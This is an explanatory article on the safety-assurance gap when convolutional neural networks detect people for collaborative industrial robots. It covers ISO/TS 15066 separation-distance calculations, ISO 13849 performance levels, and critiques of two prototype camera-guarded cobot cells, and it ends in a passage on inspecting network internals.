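# Convolutional neural networks in industrial cobots: the assurance gap in learned vision around people

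## How cobots keep people safe, and what a vision network does

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot used for tasks in which people may enter its working space while it runs. Most industrial robots stand behind fences, but a cobot works without one so that it can drive screws or hold a part while a person works at the same bench. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the first cobots in 1996. Those machines were harmless because they could not move under their own power; the worker pushed and the cobot only steered. Today's cobots have motors to move them, so their safety depends on limits to speed and force, and on sensors that detect where people are. Engineers would like to detect people with cameras and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are programs that learn from example pictures to find people and objects in an image.

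A worker is fitting parts to an engine block beside such an arm when a screw rolls away. The worker reaches after it, into the path of the arm, which is moving at one metre per second. A sensor has to detect the hand, a controller has to turn the signal into a stop command, and the brakes have to stop the arm, all before the hand and arm meet. The same chain has to work years later, with a worn relay and dust on the lens. Safety engineers treat the distance needed to stop as a matter of geometry, and have separate rules for reliability, which is how often the chain may fail.

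### Keeping a distance, or softening the blow

The rules on distance come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 as *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. It describes four ways for people and robots to work together. In the first, the robot stands still while a person is near. In the second, it moves only as a person guides it by hand. The other two, speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting, let the robot move under its own program with people around, and cameras are used in these two.

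Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it always keeps a minimum distance from people. The robot itself usually cannot measure that distance. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe external observer systems as performing this function, and the builder of the cell has to add them.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the thresholds for pain and injury. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes it as a cap on the kinetic energy that reaches the person. A body part that behaves like a spring of stiffness k and tolerates a force F can absorb an energy of F²/2k. Setting that equal to the energy of the impact gives a top speed of F/√(μk), where μ is the product of the effective masses of the robot and the body part divided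 by their sum. An arm therefore has to move more slowly if it is heavier or might strike a body part with a lower force limit.

The specification also separates transient contact, where the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps it against something, and sets lower limits for clamping. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured forces and pressures for a robot that tightens screws on an engine block. From the quasi-static limits, they calculated allowable speeds of 50 mm/s near the skull and lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, chest and arms, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. The robot could otherwise run at 1,600 mm/s, but without a sensor to detect who is near, it must always run at 50 mm/s.

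A cobot can save time by combining the two modes, running fast while people are far away and dropping to a harmless speed when they come close. In Bricher and Müller's cell, the screwing cycle took 35.1 seconds at the constant low speed, 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner, and 22.8 seconds with a camera and a network that labels individual body parts. The trial had one test person and one task, so the exact saving means little for other factories, but in general, better knowledge of where people are lets the robot spend less time at low speed.

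### Scanners and light curtains

The devices factories already use to keep people safe don't need to recognise a person. A light curtain, for example, is a row of parallel infrared beams between two posts, and the robot stops when something opaque blocks a beam. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard as S = K·T + C. K is an assumed approach speed (1,600 mm/s for a walking body, 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand), and T is the time from detection to standstill. C = 8(d − 14) allows for how far a limb can reach between the beams before it blocks one, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With d = 30 mm and a stop in 0.4 seconds, a curtain that guards against people walking in has to stand at least 768 mm from the hazard.

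A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually not far above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two working cells with such a scanner. An inner protective field surrounds the robot, and an outer warning field surrounds that. The robot runs at full speed when a person is outside the warning field, slows linearly as they move from its outer boundary towards the protective field, and stays still while they are inside the protective field. The paper models this as a simple ramp partly because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance tests.

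A scanner cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so it stops the robot for both. Bajrami and colleagues point out that a larger field allows the robot to move faster but also covers more of the aisle, so passers-by keep stopping the robot. They also cite a survey of German system integrators, the firms that build robots into working cells, in which 75 percent said that safety standards limit what their cobots can achieve.

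### The separation distance, term by term

ISO/TS 15066 sets the smallest permissible distance between a person and the moving robot as a sum of six lengths:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The largest term is usually S_h, the distance the person covers before the robot stops. Bricher and Müller explain that if no sensor measures how fast people move, the designer has to assume 1.6 m/s at separations above half a metre and 2.0 m/s at closer range, where reaching speed matters more than walking speed.

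In this example, an arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, the arm then brakes at a constant rate to a stop in 0.3 seconds, and the sensor detects objects 30 mm across. These values, and the two allowances for measurement error, are illustrative and do not describe any particular product.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Length |
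|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's motion during reaction and braking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Robot's motion during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Robot's motion while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion before the sensor responds | 8 × (30 − 14) mm | 0.13 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | assumed | 0.01 m |
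| S_p | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.08 m |

The walker's movement accounts for well over half of the total. Slowing the arm to 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, reduces the distance to 0.68 m. A controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest arm speed that still leaves room to stop at the present distance.

Each extra tenth of a second of processing adds 26 cm to the required separation distance, because person and robot both keep moving. Neural networks take longer to process an image than a scanner takes to time a reflection. Bricher and Müller measured the worst delay from image to reduced robot speed for four kinds of network. The one that draws a box round a person took up to 370 milliseconds, during which a person walks 592 mm. The one that labels individual body parts took up to 812 milliseconds, or 1,299 mm of walking, but it was much more accurate. Its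 position errors were 7 to 15 cm depending on the direction, against 35 to 77 cm for the box. If a designer picks a network by accuracy alone, the longer delay may increase S_h by as much as the accuracy reduces Z_d.

The assumed walking speed matters as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a table-top task but assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. In the example above, that lower speed would shorten the distance from 1.08 m to 0.76 m. It may well be reasonable for a seated worker, but somebody has to justify this assumption about people in the risk assessment.

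### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO/TS 15066 was a supplement to the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218. Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers complete robot installations, and its 2025 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, includes most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066. The separation distance is now in a normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which gives guidance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They note that the limits cover 29 regions of the body, and that the main text now requires integrators to measure forces and pressures in applications where the robot may touch people.

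The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative, since the hazard depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. A robot may be harmless when it sorts foam chips but dangerous when it holds a blade. An assessor therefore has to judge a camera in a particular place, watching particular work, because a vision network cannot be safe in general either.

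### How reliable is reliable enough

Stopping when someone approaches is a safety function, meaning one whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, grades how reliably a control system carries out such a function. The grades, called performance levels (PL), run from a to e, and each corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous here if the robot keeps moving when it should have stopped. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily costs money but does not count as dangerous.

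| Performance level | PFHD, from (inclusive) | PFHD, to below | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 | 0.00001 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | 10 to 100 million hours |

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part for robot manufacturers, required PL d for all robots. The 2025 edition requires only PL b for Class I robots, which weigh no more than 10 kg, push with no more than 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. All other robots, which would include the arm in the example above, are Class II and still need PL d.

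Engineers establish PL d by calculation, because observing a device would take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below one in a million hours, they would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years of continuous running. The calculation combines each component's known mean time to dangerous failure with how the components are wired together and the share of faults that the system's self-tests catch.

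ISO 13849-1 calls the wiring the category. Categories B and 1 have a single channel from sensor to brake and no self-test. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the single channel at intervals, and can reach PL d at most. Category 3 has two channels that monitor each other, so that no single fault removes the safety function, and Category 4 also withstands faults that build up between tests. The self-tests must detect at least 60 percent of dangerous faults in Categories 2 and 3, and at least 99 percent in Category 4. Designers must also show that one event, such as a voltage surge, will not disable both channels at once.

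All of this deals with random failures, in which a sound part breaks at an unpredictable moment but at a measured average rate. Systematic failures recur whenever their cause is present. Programming errors and mistakes in the specification cause systematic failures, and duplication doesn't protect against them, because two copies of a faulty program go wrong on the same input. The failure rates in parts catalogues don't cover them either. The standard therefore requires a disciplined design process, with a written specification, reviews, and tests of each function against the specification.

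When a CNN misses a person, the failure is systematic, because a network with fixed weights computes the same output from the same image every time. If it misses someone crouching in grey overalls on a grey floor, it will tend to keep missing them while they stay crouched. Small changes in light and camera noise may make the detection flicker, but the cause of the misses remains. Engineers can calculate a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) for the processor that runs the network, but that figure doesn't include the network's failure to detect a crouching person.

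### From pixels to a detection

A computer stores a colour image as a table of brightness values. An image of 640 by 480 pixels, the size Bajrami and colleagues used, holds 921,600 numbers, three for each pixel. A CNN turns that table into a short list of objects by repeating one simple operation, convolution, many times.

Convolution uses a small grid of weights called a filter. The program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Here is a patch of grey values with a dark area on the left and a bright one on the right, next to a filter that responds to such an edge:

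```
 patch            filter
 10  10  200      -1  0  1
 10  10  200      -1  0  1
 10  10  200      -1  0  1
```

Each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, so the sum is 570. Over an evenly lit patch, the products cancel and the result is 0. If the bright side were on the left instead, the result would be −570. The program then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the sum, until it has built a new table that maps where in the image that kind of edge occurs.

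The next step, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero, so the 570 stays and the −570 becomes 0. Without some step of this kind, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution, and extra layers would add nothing.

A layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters in parallel, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Each value in a deeper layer therefore depends on a larger area of the image. With 3 × 3 filters, a value depends on 9 pixels after one layer, 25 after two and 49 after three. In most networks the area grows much faster, because they also shrink the maps along the way. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and shapes, and the last to features that correlate with a person being present.

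A vision network's weights start as random numbers, and a training program, rather than an engineer, adjusts them using images in which people have labelled the objects by hand. For each image, the program compares the network's output with the label and computes a penalty, often the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer. If the label is "person", a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the penalty, and adjusts all the weights, often many millions, slightly in the direction that lowers it. The penalty shrinks over many passes through the images, but the procedure provides no explanation of why a given weight ended up with its final value.

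For each object it finds, the finished detector outputs a box, given by its centre, width and height, and a score between 0 and 1. A depth camera can then supply the distance to whatever is inside the box. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a box as a person. Suppose one frame yields a box with score 0.83 around a standing worker, another with 0.41 around a second worker half hidden by a pallet, and a third with 0.35 around a coat on a trolley. With a threshold of 0.5, the system fails to report the second worker, an error called a false negative, or miss. With a threshold of 0.3, it detects both workers but also stops the robot for the coat. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce misses at the risk of more needless stops, but it can't eliminate misses, because a network may give a real person no box at all. In Bricher and Müller's recordings of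 a person lifting boxes 3.5 m from the camera, the bounding-box detector failed to give a usable position in 7 percent of samples, while a network that traces the body's outline failed in none.

Many newer detectors add attention layers, which compute the output for each region of the image as a weighted mix of information from all the other regions. This helps the network detect a half-hidden person when the clue is elsewhere in the image. The weights still come from labelled examples, and the designers still cannot tell from them what the network will do with the next image. Cobot research usually uses CNNs, but this problem applies to all learned vision.

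### The missing specification of "person"

The specification for a light curtain fits on a page. The curtain must switch its output off within a stated number of milliseconds when an opaque object of at least a stated diameter enters the plane of the beams. A technician can check this with a rod of that diameter. The ways a curtain can fail are also known, and it can be designed so that most of them stop the robot. A dead emitter, for example, has the same effect as a blocked beam.

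Nobody can write a comparable rule for "person" in terms of pixels, because a person may be upright or bent double, in a white coat or a welding mask, or behind a crate with one forearm showing. The network learns from labelled images instead. It treats as a person whatever resembles the things that people labelled "person" in those images, in some respect determined by training. The labels often come from outside the factories where the networks are used. Bricher and Müller's box detector was trained on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and Bajrami and colleagues used a published body-pose network in factories without retraining it.

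A light curtain also has no definition of a person, but it doesn't need one because it stops the robot for anything opaque. This crude rule is why the trolley halts production. A camera with a CNN is useful because it can let the trolley pass, but safety then depends on distinguishing trolleys from people. The ability that makes the camera useful therefore also creates the need for a definition of a person, which a larger network or a sharper lens would not supply.

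A partial remedy is to declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as light, clothing, poses and layout, in which the system is meant to work. Bricher and Müller do something like this when they restrict their error estimates to people within 6 m of the camera, because the depth readings become too poor beyond that. Distance is easy to state and check, but poses are harder. When a person sat 6 m away, their body-part network located the left forearm in every sample. When a person sat at 5.5 m with arms stretched out, it failed to locate that forearm in 41 percent of samples. An engineer who wrote "seated, up to 6 m" into the design domain would have included both cases, and would have had no reason to suspect the difference without happening to test it. The worker reaching after the screw would also have an arm outstretched.

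The assurance gap is the difference between the evidence a safety function must have and the evidence that can be produced for a learned one. Part of the gap is numerical. PL d requires a dangerous failure rate below one in a million hours, but a network has no list of components from which to calculate its rate of misses. Bricher and Müller suggest using their percentages of failed detections as an empirical basis for estimating reliability figures under ISO 13849-1. That seems optimistic, because a share of samples from three-minute recordings of one person is not a rate per hour of factory work, and the standard's reliability figures describe parts that break. The rest of the gap concerns explanation. Tests against a specification are the standard's main defence against systematic failures, but the central term of the network's specification is undefined.

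A network can have an assurance gap without being worse than a scanner at finding people. A scanner that sweeps one plane near the floor cannot detect a hand above it, while a camera may well do so. However, the scanner's blind spots depend on geometry, so an engineer can draw them on the floor plan before anyone switches the robot on.

### Guarding people and guiding the task

Most cameras on cobots don't raise this problem because they play no part in protecting people. A camera that finds a screw hole, for example, only guides the task. If its network mistakes a shadow for the hole, the robot spoils a part, but the scanner still stops the arm if a worker leans in. The network becomes part of a safety function, and needs a performance level, only when the robot depends on its output to stop or slow down for people.

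Bajrami and colleagues used their camera only to help design the protective field, and left the guarding to the laser scanner. Over several shifts, the camera recorded where people stood in the two cells, and a program used the record to propose a better field. In one cell the proposal cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and output across the two cells rose by 9 percent on average. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal. The companies would not have allowed the installation without these restrictions. Bajrami and colleagues argue that an error in the vision software could lead to a poor proposal but could not make the cell unsafe.

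Other designs are harder to classify. In the cell that Zhang and colleagues built, a camera tracks the worker's hands ten times a second, and the control program pushes the arm away from them as if by a spring. A hand reaching at 2 m/s travels 20 cm between updates, and if the tracker loses the hand, the push stops. The tracker helps steer the robot, but it is also a safety function, whatever its designers call it, unless something else in the cell, such as a scanner or a tested force limit, would still protect the worker with the camera unplugged.

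## Two prototype cobot cells guarded by cameras and neural networks

Researchers have built a few cobot cells in which the robot slows down or stops based on what a CNN detects in camera images, which makes the network part of the safety function. Two of these cells have enough published detail to trace a safety decision from the image to the robot. Both are prototypes, and neither research group claims that its cell is ready for a factory.

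### The S2DeMa cell

S2DeMa (safe sensing and decision making) is a framework from CSI:Cobot, a demonstrator project on cobot safety. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues explain how to build it with widely available cameras. In their example, a Kinect V2 camera views one robot and one operator from above, and a CNN called Mask R-CNN finds both in the image. For each object, the network outputs a box, a class (operator or robot), a score, and a mask that marks which pixels inside the box belong to the object.

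A program then checks whether the operator's box overlaps the robot's. It rates the situation as safe if they don't overlap, potentially dangerous if they overlap by up to 10 pixels, and dangerous if they overlap by more. Depending on the rating, the system can slow the robot or warn the operator. Ten pixels is a tiny part of a two-million-pixel image, so an approaching operator passes through the middle rating almost immediately.

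Wang and colleagues call these thresholds rather conservative. They have a point, since a rectangle around an outstretched arm also includes a lot of empty floor, so the boxes will usually overlap before the bodies touch. However, the rule allows no distance for stopping. In the worked example of the separation distance, the person and the arm together covered 0.89 m between detection and standstill, and the gap can easily be smaller than that by the time two boxes begin to overlap.

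The guidance contains two incompatible descriptions of the training data. In one, 3,000 of the 32,028 images are real and the rest are simulated. In the other, the total is the same, with 24,021 images for training and 8,007 for testing, but half are real and half simulated. According to the more detailed description, the simulator produced pictures of the robot only, so people appear in at most 2,000 images, all of them real and taken from MS COCO. Few of COCO's everyday photographs show people from directly above, as the camera in the cell does.

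COCO's labels also have gaps. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators relabel its 5,000 validation images, and experts then checked a sample of 600. The original labels left out 13.1 percent of the visible objects, mostly ones that were small, crowded together or partly hidden, as a worker behind a pallet would be. This figure covers all 80 object classes in the validation images, so the rate for people in the much larger training set may be higher or lower. But any unlabelled person in a training image counts as background, and the training program penalises the network for detecting them.

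### Treating doubt as absence

The S2DeMa program discards every detection with a score below 80 percent. This makes people less safe, although Wang and colleagues present it as a safety measure. Suppose an operator bends down beside the arm and the network gives the box around the operator a score of 70 percent. The program deletes the box, finds no overlap, and rates the situation as safe.

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible errors. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, do this for cameras on cars. Let λ be the number of false alarms that one would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a given box contains a real object. Discarding the box then costs λp on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p. Keeping it is the cheaper choice whenever

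p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25, which means counting a needless stop as four times as bad as a missed person. If a missed person were as bad as a thousand needless stops, the threshold should be about 0.001. Presumably nobody at CSI:Cobot weighed the errors this way, and the 80 percent threshold came from ordinary computer vision, where false detections are a nuisance and a missed object rarely hurts anyone.

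A very low threshold produces many false alarms. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on driving images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Lowering it until it missed no more than 20 percent produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A robot cell would do better, because street scenes contain many small and distant objects, but a robot that stops for every coat and shadow is also useless. Workers notice needless stops and complain about them, whereas a miss, as Taylor and colleagues point out, leaves no trace at run time. Daily experience would therefore tend to make factories raise the threshold.

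S2DeMa could have avoided the all-or-nothing choice, because it already has a middle rating. A box with a score between, say, 0.1 and 0.8 could have slowed the robot without stopping it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest something similar for cars, which should rely more on their other sensors for braking when the camera's network is unsure whether an obstacle is present. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the network can miss the operator in a single image. They expect the continuing video to make up for it, but that helps only if the network doesn't miss the operator in the next images too.

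### Why a score of 0.8 isn't an 80 percent chance

Taylor and colleagues' rule requires p to be a real probability, and a network's score usually isn't one. If it were, about 80 out of 100 detections with a score of 0.8 would be correct. A network is called calibrated if its scores match the share of correct detections at every score level.

Guo and colleagues tested networks on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A simple network with five layers had an average score close to its accuracy. A network with 110 layers was more accurate but overconfident, with an average score well above its accuracy. Their explanation starts from the penalty used in training. A correct answer with a score of 0.9 still incurs a penalty of 0.11, and raising the score to 0.99 reduces the penalty to 0.01. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, pushing the scores towards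 1 is the main way left to reduce the penalty, and the training program does so whether or not the network's accuracy on new images will justify such scores. In one run, the error on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the penalty on those images rose, so the network was classifying better but its scores were becoming less trustworthy.

Temperature scaling can correct the scores with little computation. A network first computes a raw number z for a class and converts it into a score, which for a yes-or-no question is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T, chosen with a separate set of labelled images so that the scores match the observed share of correct answers. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67, but the ranking of the detections stays the same. In a cell like S2DeMa, a program that kept its threshold at 0.8 would now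 discard the second detection, so the corrected scores would lead to more missed people.

Object detectors have the same weakness. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, compared scores with precision, the share of reported objects that are really there. For Faster R-CNN, the detector that Mask R-CNN extends, the average gap was 19 percentage points. It shrank to about 1 point when they replaced each score with the precision they had observed for similar scores. For another detector, the gap grew towards the edges of the image, which is where people enter an overhead camera's view. Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, also found poor calibration in networks that output masks.

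Missing labels may explain some of the measured gap. The 2020 tests used COCO's validation images, which Penquitt and colleagues found to be incompletely labelled, and a detector that finds an unlabelled person there has its measured precision lowered. Calibration is also improving. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites evidence that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

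Better calibration still wouldn't be enough for a safety function. A correction holds only for images like those used to compute it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, reports that calibration often breaks in new surroundings, leaving scores too high or too low, and that systems then discard correct detections because of their low scores. A threshold tuned in a laboratory may therefore discard more people under night-shift lighting. A more basic limitation is that even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that a box contains a person, and a person the network misses has no box and so no score. This is why the 2020 study could calibrate scores against precision but not against recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports.

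### A margin for the camera

S2DeMa includes a safety margin. To compare positions in the real cell, the program converts pixels into centimetres, which requires knowing exactly where the camera is. Wang and colleagues calibrated the camera five times and found that the converted positions varied with a standard deviation of 5 cm. They enlarged each box by 5, 10 or 15 cm and labelled the results 68, 95 and 99.7 percent confidence.

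Five repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 14 cm. The main problem, which more repetitions wouldn't solve, is that the percentages describe only the conversion from pixels to centimetres. If the network draws no box around the operator, the program has nothing to enlarge. If it draws the box 30 cm short because it misses an outstretched forearm, the "99.7 percent" box is still 15 cm short.

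Wang and colleagues recommend measuring precision and recall but give no values for their cell. A similar cell gives a rough idea of how often such a system misses people. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) also hung a Kinect above a small robot arm, and trained a CNN on 21,222 images to find people from above. The robot had to stop when anyone came within 80 cm of its base. In a 900-frame video, the system identified people in this stop zone with 97.9 percent accuracy, 99.5 percent precision and 91.5 percent recall, so it missed about one in twelve cases where a person was in the zone. Accuracy was higher than recall because it also counts correct results for people outside the zone, who made up about three quarters of the cases. Across the whole scene, most misses occurred because the system did not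 detect the person at all, rather than because it placed them in the wrong zone, even though a tracking program was meant to predict people's positions whenever the detector lost them.

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time. They compare its average stopping time, 64 to 76 milliseconds, with the 86 milliseconds that a person needs to walk from the edge of the zone to the fully extended gripper. They measure stopping time from the moment the vision system sends its message to the robot, so they leave out the time needed to take and process the image. The comparison also doesn't apply when the system sends no message. They treat position error as negligible and leave it out of the separation distance.

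Wang and colleagues are more cautious, warning that S2DeMa has no certification for industrial use and "should not be relied upon as the sole safety system". A cell that follows this advice also needs a scanner or a tested force limit, and the safety argument would then depend on that device.

### Four networks on a screwing task

Bricher and Müller's cell is the more informative of the two because they measured their networks' delays and errors and accounted for them in the separation distance. Their robot, a seven-joint KUKA LBR iiwa, tightens three screws on an engine block while a worker does other jobs on the same block. A depth camera monitors the robot and the worker.

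They tried four networks in turn. One draws a box round the person, one traces the body's outline, one estimates the positions of the joints, and one labels each pixel with a body part. All four methods date from 2014 to 2018, so current networks on current hardware would probably be faster and more accurate.

A computer with a graphics card runs the network, which finds the points on the worker's body closest to the robot. Another program computes the distance from these points to a box-shaped hull around the arm and commands a lower speed if the distance is too short. The KUKA robot accepts such commands only through safety-rated inputs, so the program sends them through a safety-rated controller. The controller relays commands to the robot dependably but can't correct them, so if the network misses the worker, the controller will still relay permission to run at full speed.

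To measure the delay, Bricher and Müller had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in front of the camera and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image. The system then had to finish processing that image before it could start on the next one, so most steps ran twice. A person could also step into view just after an image is taken, so the maximum delay matters more than the average. However, each maximum comes from only five minutes of measurement, and a longer run might have found a longer delay.

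To estimate the position errors, the researchers attached 25 markers to one person and compared the networks' output with motion-capture measurements while the person stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted boxes. For each axis, they added the average error and the standard deviation.

### Delay and error as distance

These measurements are enough to work out a separation distance for each network. The position error Z_d is the length of the vector formed by the errors on the three axes. For the network that estimates joints, the errors are 131, 57 and 206 mm, so

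Z_d = √(131² + 57² + 206²) = 251 mm

The distance the person moves, S_h, is the maximum latency multiplied by a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The robot's own delay and position error add 2 cm. The resulting distances are illustrative and don't appear in Bricher and Müller's paper.

| Network's output | Maximum latency | S_h | Z_d | S_p | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box round the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.93 m | 1.54 m | 24.8 s |
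| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.64 m | 1.55 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.25 m | 0.76 m | 22.8 s |
| Labelled body parts | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.19 m | 1.51 m | 22.8 s |

Three of the networks need a distance of about 1.5 m. The body-part network is more accurate than the box network, but its longer delay cancels nearly all of that gain. The joint network is the fastest and nearly the most accurate, and it needs only half the distance.

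The required separation distance is probably larger for all of them. Bricher and Müller leave out the stopping distance S_s because their robot slows down instead of stopping. They also allow only 5 mm for S_r, the robot's motion during the reaction time. The arm travels that far in the 3 milliseconds it takes to read its joint angles, but it keeps moving while the network processes the image. If it moves towards the person at its full 1.6 m/s, it could cover up to another 0.49 m with the joint network and 1.30 m with the body-part network. The separation distances would then be about 1.2 m and 2.8 m.

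The error estimates are optimistic too. They use the average plus one standard deviation, which about one in six errors will exceed if errors follow a bell curve. They also pool many poses, which hides the ones with large errors. When the person sat 5.5 m from the camera with arms stretched out, the joint network misplaced the left forearm by an average of 1.74 m along one axis alone, seven times the error included in its separation distance. A usable bound would need a stated probability and would have to hold for difficult poses as well.

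### The person missing from the formula

A designer who considered only separation distance would choose the joint network, but it also fails to locate limbs most often. It missed the right upper arm in 31 percent of samples both when the person stood 2.5 m from the camera and when the person sat at 4 m. When the person walked from side to side at 4.5 m, it missed the right forearm in 23 percent. The body-part network found every limb in nearly all the standing and sitting poses, although it also had the worst single result, missing the forearm in 41 percent of samples.

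None of this affects the calculation, because S_p is the distance required between the robot and a detected person. When the network detects nobody, there is no measured position, so the program has no distance to compare with S_p, however large Z_d is. Misses can even make Z_d look smaller, because a sample without a prediction has no position error. If the network finds nobody in the hardest images, the large errors it might have made there don't count towards Z_d.

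C, the allowance for intrusion before the sensor responds, comes closest to a term for an undetected person. Bricher and Müller set it to zero. They argue that one pixel covers at most 8.5 mm at a distance of 4 m, that the standard's formula adds an allowance only above 14 mm, and that Z_d already includes the uncertainty in depth. But a network doesn't detect a person from a single pixel. How much of a forearm must be visible before it responds depends on its training and can't be calculated from the camera's resolution. S2DeMa's 5 cm margin has the same flaw, because it too accounts for the camera but not the network.

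A temporary missed detection could in principle count as extra latency, adding 1.6 m to the required separation distance for every second it lasts. That would require a limit on how long misses last, which neither group measured.

### What the saved time is worth

Higher productivity is the reason to accept this trouble. In Bricher and Müller's cell, the body-part network saved about four seconds per screwing cycle compared with the laser scanner. If the robot were the bottleneck and ran without a break, it would complete about 1,260 cycles in an eight-hour shift instead of 1,070. They repeated each measurement ten times, and cycle times with either system varied by only about half a second, so the difference is real for this cell.

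Bricher and Müller attribute the scanner's longer cycle to its cautious allowance for intrusion, but that can't be the whole explanation. The box and body-part networks need almost the same separation distance, yet the cycle is two seconds shorter with the body-part network. Much of the gain probably comes from the speed limits. A scanner or a box can't show which part of the body is closest, so the robot has to assume the worst case and slow to 50 mm/s, the limit for the skull and lower legs. If the network identifies a hand as the closest part, the robot may run at 100 mm/s.

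This gain depends on the network detecting every relevant body part. If the worker leans over the block and the network detects the hand but misses the head, the robot moves at twice the speed allowed near a skull, with four times the kinetic energy. If the network missed the worker altogether, the cycle would be even shorter, because nothing would trigger the lower speed. Cycle time is the same whether the network correctly reports a clear workspace or has overlooked somebody, so a short cycle is no evidence that the system works.

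Bricher and Müller describe their framework as a feasibility study, not a deployable safety system. They list what is still missing, including several cameras with cross-checked results, fail-safe behaviour and certification. In the meantime, a factory could keep the scanner as independent protection, in line with the warning about S2DeMa. But the scanner would then slow the robot for anyone in its field, regardless of the network's output, and the cycle would go back to about 27 seconds. To save the four seconds, the factory has to let the network override the scanner when it detects nobody close by, and neither cell provides evidence of how often the network is wrong in those cases.

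## What can be learned by looking inside a vision network

An assessor who can't get a reliable miss rate could try inspecting the network itself, but a network is harder to check than the program in a safety controller. One line of a controller's program might open the motor contactor whenever a light curtain switches off. The assessor can compare that line with the specification and check that no other line overrides it. A CNN's program is also readable, but it only multiplies and adds, and it would be much the same if the network detected screws instead of people. The weights hold what the network has learned. Researchers have found real faults using several methods for working out what the weights do, but a safety function also needs evidence about the faults that nobody has found.

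### How a network represents an arm

Each filter produces a map called a channel, and the values in it are called activations. A layer with 256 filters therefore produces 256 activations for each position in the image. Together, they are the network's internal representation of whatever is at that position.

Most units in a vision network are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Networks also commonly spread one concept over many units, which is called a distributed representation. Inspection would be fairly easy without these complications, for example if one channel responded only to arms and another only to helmets. Such specialised units do occur occasionally, like the recognisable edge filters in the early layers of Inception, a well-known image classifier, but *ESSI* (2026) describes them as the exception.

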